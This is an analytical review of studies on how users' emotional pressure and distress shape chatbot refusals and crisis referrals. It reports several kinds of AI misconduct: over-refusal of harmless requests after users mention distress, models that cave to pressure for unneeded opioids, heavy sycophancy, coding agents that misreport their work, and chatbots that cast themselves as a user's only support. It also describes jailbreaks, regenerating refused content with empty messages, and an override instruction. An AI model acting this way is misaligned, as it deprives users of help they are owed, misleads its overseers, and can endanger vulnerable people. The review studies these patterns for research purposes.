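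The 2B model's refusals of plain requests rose from 41.9% to 75.7% when the researchers added twice as much of the feature. This may have little to do with sycophancy, because adding randomly chosen features sometimes increased those refusals just as much. Wang and colleagues don't report testing random features under pressure, so the recovery there might also come partly from disturbing the model during training.

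The experiment differs in several ways from a conversation with an upset user. Each message started a new conversation, so no model had already refused the request. The added passages also included an instruction to comply, so the effect of emotion can't be separated from the effect of that instruction. The passages included praise and appeals for trust, which are not distress, and none contained a threat of self-harm. The pressure also never increased from one message to the next, so the results can't show whether a more desperate message works better than a mildly upset one.

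### Mixed results from other models

*FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models complied with harmful requests slightly more often after a stressful story. The researchers gave ten models a short text before each request. After stressful stories, such as a first-person account of an ambush or a hurricane, the models complied with 2.61% of requests, compared with 1.58% after neutral texts. Relaxing stories made no difference. The effect of stress was statistically significant in five models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.1, but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini or Grok 4.1 Fast.

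The models received the stories in the system prompt, not as a user's plea. Even if pleading had the same effect, users would be unlikely to notice it, because reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 3,000 messages with pleading and 3,000 without. *Say It Differently* (2025) also reports that fearful and compassionate wording were among the styles that weakened refusals most.

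Expressing distress worked no better than other kinds of pressure in simulated medical appointments. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as doctors, with another model playing a patient who kept asking for an unnecessary brain scan, antibiotic or opioid over ten rounds. Patients who expressed fear got what they wanted in 36.1% of conversations. Those who instead cited studies, mentioned friends who had received the treatment, challenged the doctor's judgment or acted as if the matter were settled succeeded in 35.1% to 39.3%. None of the differences between tactics was statistically significant.

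The model mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini never gave in, while Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time. The request also mattered, with frightened patients getting the scan in 50.5% of conversations but the opioid in 22.1%.

Peng and colleagues did not include a patient who calmly repeated the request, so their study can't show whether pressure helped at all. A model with a 4.4% chance of agreeing in each round, whatever the patient said, would also give in during about 36% of conversations. Still, the results suggest that fear works no better on these models than other kinds of pressure. A user who can get the same result by citing a study has less reason to become more upset.

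### When distress makes a chatbot refuse more

Some models become more cautious when a user seems vulnerable. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models that could use tools, giving each one 176 harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, preceded by a short introduction about the user's job and hobbies. One version of the introduction also disclosed an unspecified mental health condition.

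With the disclosure, GPT-5.2 refused 59.1% of the harmful tasks, compared with 52.8% without it. Claude Opus 4.5 also refused more of the harmless tasks, 46.0% instead of 38.1%. GPT-5 mini refused slightly fewer harmful tasks, 47.2% instead of 50.0%. The effects were modest, and not all remained statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons.

When Yildirim added a standard instruction meant to override refusals, the disclosure lowered GPT-5.2's refusals of harmful tasks from 64.2% to 56.2% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 92.0% to 95.5%. Yildirim's results may not apply to someone who is pleading, because the disclosure was a calm statement of fact.

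*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by putting an emotional statement in front of otherwise identical requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3 8B. Compliance with harmful requests did not rise in either model. In one example, the model reassured the user but never answered the question. The emotional statements shifted the models' internal activity towards a pattern associated with refusal. When the researchers counteracted this shift, refusals of harmless emotional requests fell to 7.3% in both models.

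Refusing a harmless request could teach a user to hide distress. Someone who gets a task done only after deleting a mention of depression may leave it out next time. The assistant would then have less information about a person who might need help. The extra refusals could also upset users further, as Linehan's account of unheard messages predicts, even though showing distress makes a refusal more likely.

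On this evidence, users of the better-defended commercial models have little reason to expect that distress will get them something a calm request wouldn't. Users of other models may have more reason, but we can't tell how much more, because none of these studies compares calm and upset user replies to the same refusal from a commercial chatbot.

Even where emotion weakens refusals, stronger emotion may not weaken them further. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) describes tests in which models received the same harmful request spoken with different emotions and intensities. Some emotions led to far more unsafe answers than others, but moderate intensity was often riskier than strong intensity. If typed messages work the same way, a user who learned which messages succeeded would settle on moderate distress instead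 of escalating further.

### How companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users

Distress can change a chatbot's response even when the user hasn't asked for anything it would refuse. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. An AI model sorted the users' messages into five categories, such as emotional distress and requests for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement.

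The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain a chatbot's behaviour. The estimates describe how the chatbots behaved, and can't be used to tell what the companies trained them to do. Overall, the estimates predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts of past replies.

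The chatbots tended to engage more with distress than with small talk, which they mostly answered with small talk. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give practical advice than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30 points). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response. Some of these differences may come from the users, because the Character.AI and Replika users had donated their own conversations, while the GPT-4.1 users were taking part in a four-week study.

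A follow-up question could reward distress in a user who mainly wants attention, even if the chatbot grants no request. During the study, GPT-4.1's chance of asking a follow-up question when a user expressed inner distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Its chance of setting a boundary, disagreeing or referring the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week, and very little of that rise came from disagreement. The mix of users' messages stayed stable, although users may have made deeper disclosures that the message categories didn't capture.

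The GPT-4.1 chatbot could remember earlier conversations, which may explain how its responses changed from week to week, even if its parameters stayed fixed. It set more limits over time, unlike a parent who gets worn down. That could lead some users to express more distress to get the same attention, or to stop seeking attention from the chatbot. Chu and colleagues did not test either possibility, or whether the chatbots ever granted requests they had refused.

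## Seventeen chatbots and a user who keeps declining outside help

When a user mentions suicide, a chatbot will usually suggest contacting a crisis line, a clinician or a friend. Some users don't want this and decline. This reverses the roles in the earlier example, because the user refuses and the chatbot can either repeat the suggestion or give in. If the user wanted the suggestions to stop, giving in rewards the refusal.

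Many people could be in this position. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of ChatGPT users each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Every message to the chatbots came from a script, not human users.

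### A user who says no ten times

Each conversation began with one of 15 opening messages, which clinicians had adapted from a standard scale of suicide risk. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five thoughts of suicide, and five an intent to act. The researchers sent each message to each chatbot ten times, in a new conversation each time.

Whenever the chatbot's reply contained a referral, the scripted user declined it, up to ten times. A referral meant any suggestion to contact a person or service outside the conversation, or to be near another person. The first refusal was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Nepal and colleagues define a chatbot's persistence as the number of refusals it withstood before it stopped recommending outside help. The scripted user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history.

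The simulated user never became more upset. The researchers kept the refusals in the same register, "without escalation or hostility", and always used them in the same order. The results therefore apply to a user who calmly declines help, and can't show how a chatbot would treat someone whose distress grows with each message.

A small model from Mistral, a company whose models were not being tested, checked after each reply whether it contained a referral. Grok 4.3 later coded the replies for other features, such as questions about the user's safety. A team member coded 100 replies without seeing Grok's answers, and 90.9% of their judgments matched.

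The two models' labels for referrals matched in 98.6% of replies, but less often in the replies that ended a run of referrals. Grok labeled 209 of those 1,831 replies as containing a referral, often a passing mention of a crisis line or a suggestion to be near other people. When the researchers counted one more refusal for the chatbot in each of these cases, no chatbot's average rose by more than 0.21.

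### What followed each message

Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

Other tests have found chatbots less reliable. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that they are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, Scale AI tested 25 models in that research on 718 dialogues written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, and in about 35% of the dialogues the models recognized the distress but offered no resources.

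The wording of the messages may explain part of the gap. Nepal and colleagues' script mentioned death or suicide immediately, but people in a realistic dialogue may only hint at it. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which simulated conversations with mental health chatbots, lists a pattern in which a chatbot recognizes a direct statement about suicide but misses an indirect one. Users of such a chatbot have a reason to mention suicide directly if they want concern, or only hint at it if they want to avoid a referral.

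The chatbots responded very differently to the first refusal. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 withstood 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash withstood 9.94. Eight chatbots gave way at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, though, the chatbot was still referring the user to help after the tenth refusal. The table shows seven of the chatbots, from most to least persistent. The first and last columns of figures are percentages of conversations, and the middle two are percentages of replies to refusals.

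| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 11.0 | 26.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 99.2 | 94.6 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 50.3 | 82.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
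| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped referring the user to outside help almost immediately when the user declined, while Gemini 3.7 Flash never stopped. But after the subject changed, Claude Opus 5.5 referred the user to outside help again in 76% of conversations, which DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did.

The chatbots also responded differently when the user changed the subject. During the talk about medieval history, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in 0.7%. Luna's user therefore could not easily get away from questions about safety.

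The middle columns need careful reading because the script moved on as soon as a chatbot stopped referring the user to outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 usually had to answer only one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash had to answer ten. Claude's perfect score for safety questions therefore comes from about one reply per conversation.

### Where the outcome was hard to predict

The chatbots at the two extremes were also the most predictable. In each of its 150 conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped referring the user to outside help after only one or two refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped in one conversation, because a reply came back blank.

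The outcome was much less certain in the middle of the range. GPT-6 Luna's mean persistence was 4.03, but that average may describe few of its conversations. In about a fifth of them it was still recommending outside help after ten refusals, and in the rest it withstood an average of about 2.5 refusals before giving in.

This resembles a random-ratio schedule, with the end of the referrals as the reward. If every refusal had a 17.5% chance of ending the referrals, mean persistence would be about the same, but only about 15% of conversations would still include a referral after ten refusals, compared with the actual 20.7%. GPT-6 Luna's conversations therefore varied somewhat more than a constant chance would produce. The opening message may have made the referrals harder to end in some conversations. Each referral also became part of the text the model used to generate its next reply, which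 could have made another referral more likely.

The researchers repeated every opener ten times, so their transcripts could show how much of the result was due to the opener and how much to chance, but their published averages don't. If chance plays a large part, the research on occasional rewards suggests that GPT-6 Luna's users might keep declining for longer than users of a chatbot that always gave way at first. But they would be learning to repeat a calm no, since that was the only behaviour the script used.

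### What graver disclosures brought

More serious opening messages led to more referrals. The chatbots kept referring the user to outside help through an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead, 3.30 after thoughts of suicide and 4.27 after a statement of intent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between chatbots, intent was associated with 1.26 more refusals than a passive wish.

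That difference is small compared with the gap of almost ten refusals between the most and least persistent chatbots. But chatbots that always or never gave in could not change, so the others must have changed by more than the average. If eight of the 17 accounted for the whole effect, each would have withstood about 2.7 more refusals after a statement of intent.

Severity mattered more after the subject changed. The chatbots referred the user to help again in 40.0% of conversations that had begun with a passive wish to be dead, 52.6% that had begun with thoughts of suicide, and 68.4% that had begun with intent. The adjusted odds ratio between intent and a passive wish was 10.07. At that ratio, a chatbot that referred the user again 20% of the time after a passive wish would do so about 72% of the time after intent.

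The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.2. The adjusted odds ratio is larger because it compares each chatbot with itself, whereas the raw one pools all the chatbots, including those that almost always or almost never returned to the referral, whatever the user said.

For a user who wants the referrals to stop, these results are evidence against the worry about escalation. A graver disclosure made the referrals last longer and return more often, so this user would do better to say less. That could teach people to hide their distress rather than escalate it.

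The user's level of distress stayed the same throughout each conversation, so the comparison is between conversations that started at different levels. It is evidence about whether a user might open the next conversation with a more desperate message, but not about whether becoming more desperate during a conversation would work.

### If attention is the reward

Some users may want the chatbot's company more than they want the referrals to stop. For them, an offer to keep talking or a question about their safety could be the reward, and they might welcome even another referral as a sign of concern.

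The least persistent chatbots then look more rewarding, because they tended to offer themselves in place of outside help. Claude Opus 5 answered one first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety, but no longer suggested anyone else. Across the 17 chatbots, persistence had a rank correlation of −0.80 with how often a chatbot presented itself as the user's source of support. The correlation was still −0.74 when the researchers compared only replies to the first refusal, so the pattern isn't explained only by persistent chatbots having more refusals to answer.

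This result is less certain than the figures for persistence. Whether a chatbot presents itself as the user's support is a matter of interpretation, and the human coder agreed with Grok 4.3 less often about this than about any other feature analysed. Grok 4.3 found it in 35.0% of a sample of replies, while Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, found it in 14.5% of those it coded. The 17 chatbots are also not independent cases, since five came from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and three from Google. A company's general style could affect both persistence and warmth.

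Some evidence suggests that warmth attracts people. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) mentions experiments in which emotionally supportive conversations with AI affected how much people preferred its company. A user who declined outside help and was then told that the chatbot was staying might become more inclined to confide in it and less inclined to call anyone. That would reinforce declining outside help, but it would reinforce distress only if greater distress brought more warmth.

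Nepal and colleagues don't report how often chatbots offered support or asked about safety at each level of severity, which would be the most useful figures here. The odds ratio of 10.07 gives a partial answer, and under this reading it supports the opposite conclusion. A chatbot that interrupts a discussion of castles to mention a crisis line is still giving attention to the user's despair. The chatbots were much more likely to do so after a statement of intent, so a user who valued that attention would have some reason to open with a graver message.

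However, chatbots should show more concern for someone who says they are about to die, because the statement is relevant information and not just pressure. It would be a problem if people had to sound desperate to get any concern at all, but here even a passive wish to be dead brought a referral in every conversation.

The threshold might rise over time in chatbots that remember earlier conversations. *TherapyProbe* describes "crisis fatigue", in which a chatbot starts to treat repeated expressions of distress across sessions as routine, even as they become more severe. This resembles how the mother in Skinner's example got used to the noise. Nepal and colleagues started every conversation afresh, so their audit could not detect crisis fatigue.

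Sentio, an organization that took part in a 2025 study, reports that a chatbot did the opposite of what the audit found and became less engaged as users disclosed more suicide risk. The resulting paper, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied OLMo-2-32b and warns that withdrawal can leave people feeling dismissed or abandoned and discourage them from seeking further help. Some might learn to disclose less, while others might express more distress to get the chatbot's attention back, as Linehan describes in people who feel unheard.

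Nepal and colleagues did not test companion apps, which may offer company with even fewer referrals. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general-purpose models. Chatbots that recognized a crisis and responded warmly did not always reply safely.

### Newer versions gave way sooner

Nepal and colleagues could compare two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent in all five pairs. Most of the change came from OpenAI's two pairs, where mean persistence fell by about half. For example, it fell from 8.17 refusals in GPT-5.6 Luna to 4.03 in GPT-6 Luna. Both of Anthropic's pairs were already close to zero. Gemini Flash fell from 9.94 to 9.33, but excluding conversations that ended in a blank reply removes more than half of that drop.

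In August 2026, the research organization Transluce published an evaluation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models were better at connecting people with human support. This is compatible with Nepal and colleagues' finding, because newer models could be better than those of 2024 at offering help and still have become quicker to drop the subject. The newer version in each pair Nepal and colleagues compared also came out after the period Transluce covered.

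Companies do say they want to limit reliance on their chatbots. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests of emotional reliance. In its safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model was less likely than its predecessor to promise unconditional availability, and counted this as an improvement. The model still made such a promise when it replied that it wasn't going anywhere.

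The audit tested the models through a developer interface, without a system prompt, so they may behave differently in the companies' apps. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately 69% of the time through the developer interface and 90% on Claude.ai. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's mental health results as comparable. But Transluce found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps.

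According to Anthropic's protocol, Claude.ai shows a banner when an automated system detects that a user may be expressing suicidal thoughts. A user who has declined a referral could therefore still see a crisis line after the model has stopped mentioning it.

### Dropping the referral, or letting it rest

Nepal and colleagues argue that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify. People often turn down a first referral, and those with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Suicide prevention courses for the general public teach trainees to expect this reluctance, try to overcome it, and connect the person with help rather than become their main support.

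NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother said that neither her family nor her closest friend knew how much she was suffering, and that her therapist had no idea she was suicidal. We can't know from this case whether more referrals would have changed anything, but it shows why a chatbot's offer to be the one who listens can be dangerous, even if it is kindly meant.

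On the other view, a chatbot can respect a refusal and still check whether the user is safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral after every refusal but rarely asked whether the user was in danger, while Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral and always asked. A real person who had declined help three times might close the app, and would then get neither a referral nor a question. The audit used a scripted user who could not leave, so it counted the extra referrals but could not show whether they would drive people away.

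Repeating crisis information can also be the wrong treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports 274 cases in which models brought up crisis lines or emergency services during therapeutic exercises when doing so was clinically inappropriate. One judge warned that this could undermine the patient's trust. But these were controlled exercises, and someone who has just disclosed an intent to die is in a different situation.

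Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* asks the British regulator to monitor both dependency on chatbots and the effects of suddenly losing access to one. Setting a referral aside for a few messages seems defensible if the chatbot keeps asking about safety and later raises the referral again. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, although both usually dropped the referral early. It is unknown whether either approach leads more people to seek help, and studies of how people feel after a refusal can answer only part of that question.

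Most of the chatbots also neglected a third option, asking what was stopping the user. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked this. The most persistent chatbots had several good opportunities to ask, because the user's later refusals gave reasons, such as the belief that nobody would understand. Repeating a crisis line's number addresses few of the obstacles that users of an AI mental health service mentioned in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026): cost, waiting lists, lack of time and doubts about therapists.

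*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which proposes a way to test chatbots' responses to suicide risk, gives an example of a more useful question. The chatbot asks whether the simulated user has been able to talk to anyone else. The user replies that colleagues discuss only work and that family would worry or not understand. The chatbot could then help the user think of someone who might understand, or work out what to say to a relative. In this exchange, the user would change the chatbot's next reply more by giving a reason than by saying no again or sounding more desperate.

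## What people do and feel after a chatbot refuses

Scripted tests like the audit by Nepal and colleagues can't show whether people learn from a chatbot's concessions. Most of the evidence about real users is about an earlier step, what they do and feel just after a refusal.

### Most people stop writing

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how a refusal affects the chance that a user sends another message. The data came from two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

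People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused requests with answered ones would be misleading. Users of Koala 13B, an older model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. The adjustment works because models refuse partly at random. For example, GPT-4 Turbo received the same request for a cartoon plot, word for word, in ten conversations, and refused it nine times and granted it once.

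Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. By these estimates, about 14% of users of one version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote again after a refusal, and about 27% would have if the model had answered. Across all 13 groups, users sent another message after 14% of refusals (3,046 of about 22,200).

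Counting messages within one conversation misses some persistence, because a user who leaves after a refusal may send the same request in another conversation. WildChat identifies users by a scrambled internet address, and in the three largest groups, most of the near-identical requests that Kireyev paired came from the same address. One person sent the same long prompt in two conversations, left the one where the model refused, and continued the one where it complied.

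Other records suggest that upset users often leave too. In the student ChatGPT logs analysed in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), frustrated messages were among the strongest signs that a student was about to stop. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that health conversations typically ended soon after the user expressed a negative feeling. Users who leave after their second plea get no reward for pleading, even if the assistant would have given in to the eleventh.

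Users may also get too few refusals to learn much from them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of the replies sampled from LMSYS and under 1% of those from WildChat. At 1%, someone who sends 20 messages a day would get a refusal about every five days.

### What the others send next

Kireyev had an AI model sort the messages of users who did continue. The table gives percentages of messages that contained any text.

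| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3 | 82.8 |
| Tries a jailbreak or escalates | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Complains without asking again | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Thanks, closing or small talk | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Other | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, for example by telling it to play a character without rules. Kireyev's category also covers manipulation and threats, so the 19.5% figure does not measure distress. A tearful message could just as easily be counted as a repeated request or a complaint.

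The rise from 6.5% to 19.5% doesn't prove that refusals made anyone escalate either. If a refusal halved the number of people who continued, but everyone who would have tried a jailbreak stayed, the share trying one would double to 13% even though no more people tried. Models also tend to refuse riskier requests, whose senders may have been more willing to try a jailbreak from the start.

Another 13% of the messages after refusals were empty, compared with 0.7% after answers. An empty message prompts the model for another reply, much like a regenerate button. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users in one WildChat sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, and in a spot check the model often went on to produce what it had refused. This was also the only group in which refusals seemed to make people noticeably more likely to continue, by 8 points, although the uncertainty was large. The increase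 fell to 2 points when Kireyev compared only requests from different users, which suggests a core of persistent people accounted for most of it.

These users had found a way to get unpredictable rewards that required no distress. Kireyev looked only at the next message, so the results can't show whether a success made users quicker to try again the next time.

Open hostility was rare in a related setting. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 849 messages from programmers whose AI agents had misreported their own work. About 40% expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a comparison sample, but under 1% were abusive. Some of the dissatisfied messages also contained useful facts, such as a new test result. However, the agents had not refused these programmers anything, and the programmers probably had less at stake than someone writing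 to a former partner.

### How a refusal feels

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals in conversations about mental health. In August 2025 the researchers surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves.

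Everyone in the survey also rated examples of refusals from news stories and Reddit, most of which were bad experiences. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.1 and users gave 3.6, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Ratings varied widely within both groups. Participants expected the effects over days or longer to be better than the immediate ones (4.1 against 3.5), but they were judging other people's conversations.

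The interviews show more clearly what hurts users about a refusal. One user mentioned that, now they were older, a single drink made them tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another felt ashamed, as if they had brought up something indecent. A third became angry and sad when the chatbot would not continue, and said, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Users also complained about referrals that ignored their circumstances. One avoided the American crisis line because a call might bring the police.

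Gentle refusals did not always help. The user who had felt shame came to prefer blunt refusals, because when a chatbot politely changed the subject, they couldn't tell whether they had triggered a safety rule.

Tang and colleagues describe three reactions to refusals. One user took a refusal as a sign of getting too worked up, and began to calm down and feel better. Another accepted that the chatbot was trying to be safe but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave at least some guidance, and may have learned to try another chatbot after a refusal. None of these users describes pleading until the chatbot gave in, but six interviews can't show how common that is.

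In a randomized experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people an assistant's answers to 18 factual questions. The assistant refused none, two or four of them, with or without a short explanation. When it gave no explanation, participants rated their satisfaction with a refusal at 1.23 out of 5 if there were two refusals and 1.24 if there were four. Frustration does not seem to have built up, but the lowest possible rating was 1, so ratings had little room to fall.

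An explanation raised satisfaction to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but made no reliable difference when they were more frequent. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they could tell the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Users may therefore find even a bad answer rewarding. However, the assistant refused because it supposedly lacked information, and participants could only rate its answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would have appealed.

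### The proposal of abrupt refusal secondary harm

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a chatbot can cause psychological harm by suddenly ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It is secondary because it comes from the safeguard rather than from the original problem.

Ni and Yang argue that a user who confides in a chatbot begins to feel safe with it, and that a scripted warning then feels like rejection, often when the user most needs support. They draw on attachment theory and on the ethics of therapy, where a therapist who ends treatment without a transition has abandoned the client. They expect users to feel ashamed and helpless, and to become less willing to seek help from anyone.

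The proposed remedy, the Compassionate Completion Standard, replaces the sudden stop with a series of steps. The chatbot explains its limits before a crisis, acknowledges the user's feelings, says plainly that a safety rule applies, and offers two to four safe options. It then helps plan the next step and makes clear that the limit is not the user's fault.

Very little of this is based on data. Ni and Yang's main example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, whose author described a chatbot as completely empathetic until an automated warning interrupted. They also cite published reports of similar experiences, but they collected no data and present their standard as a hypothesis. First-hand accounts from Tang and colleagues' interviews fit the idea, as does the account of one participant in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, who found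 ChatGPT's first response cold and invalidating. Kireyev found that short refusals from GPT-4 Turbo drove away more users than long ones (17 points versus 10), so how a chatbot refuses may matter, but users who leave have not necessarily been harmed.

If Ni and Yang are right, abrupt refusals would make people more upset even if the chatbot never gave in. But one step in their standard is for the chatbot to reflect the intensity of the user's emotion, which might reward users who mainly want attention for expressing stronger emotion.

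### When a second attempt adds information

Some people who ask again get help because they have explained their purpose. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and later explains that it is for a marketing course. Each user needed some harmless information, and the researchers measured how much of it the model provided across 5,970 simulated conversations.

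The first reply supplied 11% to 38% of that information, depending on the model. By the end of the conversation, the figure was 37% to 75% if the user had clarified the purpose at least once, and 15% to 50% if they had not. The comparison between these two end figures matters most, because the score counts everything the model has provided so far and can only rise as a conversation continues. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 31% to 43% without clarification and to 65% with it.

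Individual messages showed the same pattern. The next reply scored about 16 points above the model's average when the user explained the purpose, and 7 points below it when the user challenged the refusal without adding information. A user who learned correctly from these replies would explain more and protest less.

Because the users were simulated, this shows that explaining works, but not how often people do it. Kireyev's largest category doesn't measure that either, because it counts bare repetitions together with messages that add new facts. Explaining also raised the share of conversations with a harmful reply, from 8% to 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next 80B.

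### Other reasons why distress might rise

Suppose a company finds that some users' messages have become more desperate over several months, and that its assistant sometimes gave in to them. Coercion theory predicts this pattern, but at least five other explanations predict much the same one.

Users may become more distressed because they still need what the assistant refused. Someone who hears nothing from a former partner has more reason to be upset in the third week than in the first. The company could test this by looking at similar users whose assistant never gave in. If their distress rose just as much, the concessions were probably not the cause. If an unmet need is driving the pleas, they should also stop once the user gets what they want elsewhere, whereas a learned habit could reappear when the assistant refuses something unrelated.

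A worsening illness could produce the same rise in expressed distress. If so, the distress should also appear outside the chatbot, in conversations with friends or in a weekly questionnaire, and it may well have started before the chatbot first gave in. If the user had only learned to plead, the change should appear mostly in messages that follow a refusal, and unrelated requests, such as for a recipe, should sound much as they did before.

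When a user explains a request after a refusal, the explanation can look like escalation because it may contain painful facts. A second message that describes a bereavement is sadder than the first, but also more informative. Researchers could check whether the same facts, stated calmly, get the same answer. They could also check whether the user's next request starts with the facts or with the distress, which would suggest whether the user has learned to explain or to plead.

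Users may also plead because they have reasoned that it might work, perhaps from experience with people rather than with chatbots. This explanation overlaps with reinforcement, since people can be aware that their behavior is being reinforced. But if users learn from a trustworthy source that tone no longer affects the answer, those who pleaded because they thought it might work should stop at once, while those who pleaded out of habit may continue for a while.

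Finally, the most persistent users may have been the most upset from the start. For example, a chatbot might refuse 900 calm users, half of whom leave after each refusal, and 100 desperate users, a tenth of whom leave. After three refusals, about 113 calm users and 73 desperate ones would remain. The desperate users' share of messages would rise from 10% of first messages to 39% of fourth messages, although nobody had become more upset. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare each user's later messages with that user's earlier ones.

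*What's Up, Doc?* describes users who repeatedly disagreed with a chatbot, and suggests that they were either correcting a mistake or trying to make it agree with them. Even a detailed record may not show which they were doing.

### What existing logs could and couldn't show

No published study appears to have followed users after a chatbot gave in to them and measured their later distress. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had the kind of records such a study would need. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, they analysed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking.

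More than 80% of the chatbots' messages in these logs showed signs of sycophancy, so agreement was closer to constant than occasional. Conversations also tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest, though Moore and colleagues note that such messages could either cause heavy use or result from it. They did not set out to test the effect of concessions, and because they studied 19 people chosen for having been harmed, they could not have separated that effect from the effects of illness or of how the participants were selected.

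WildChat might allow a better test with little effort. When a user sends a refused request again, the model sometimes grants it by chance. Researchers could compare how these users reacted to their next refusal with how users reacted if they had sent a near-identical request and been refused again. Users would have received the reward by chance, much as they meet refusals by chance in Kireyev's method. But users who were refused again might leave the site before meeting another refusal, and several people can share one internet address.

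### A direct test

An experiment could control who gets rewarded. Participants might solve word puzzles for a small bonus, with help from an assistant that gives one hint per puzzle and refuses more. An extra hint harms nobody, so the researchers can decide when the assistant gives in.

They would randomly assign people to three groups. In the first, the assistant never gives an extra hint. In the second, it sometimes gives one, but only in response to appeals that sound upset. Each person in the third group is paired with someone in the second and receives extra hints at the same points, whatever they write. The second and third groups would get equal help, but only the second would get it for sounding upset.

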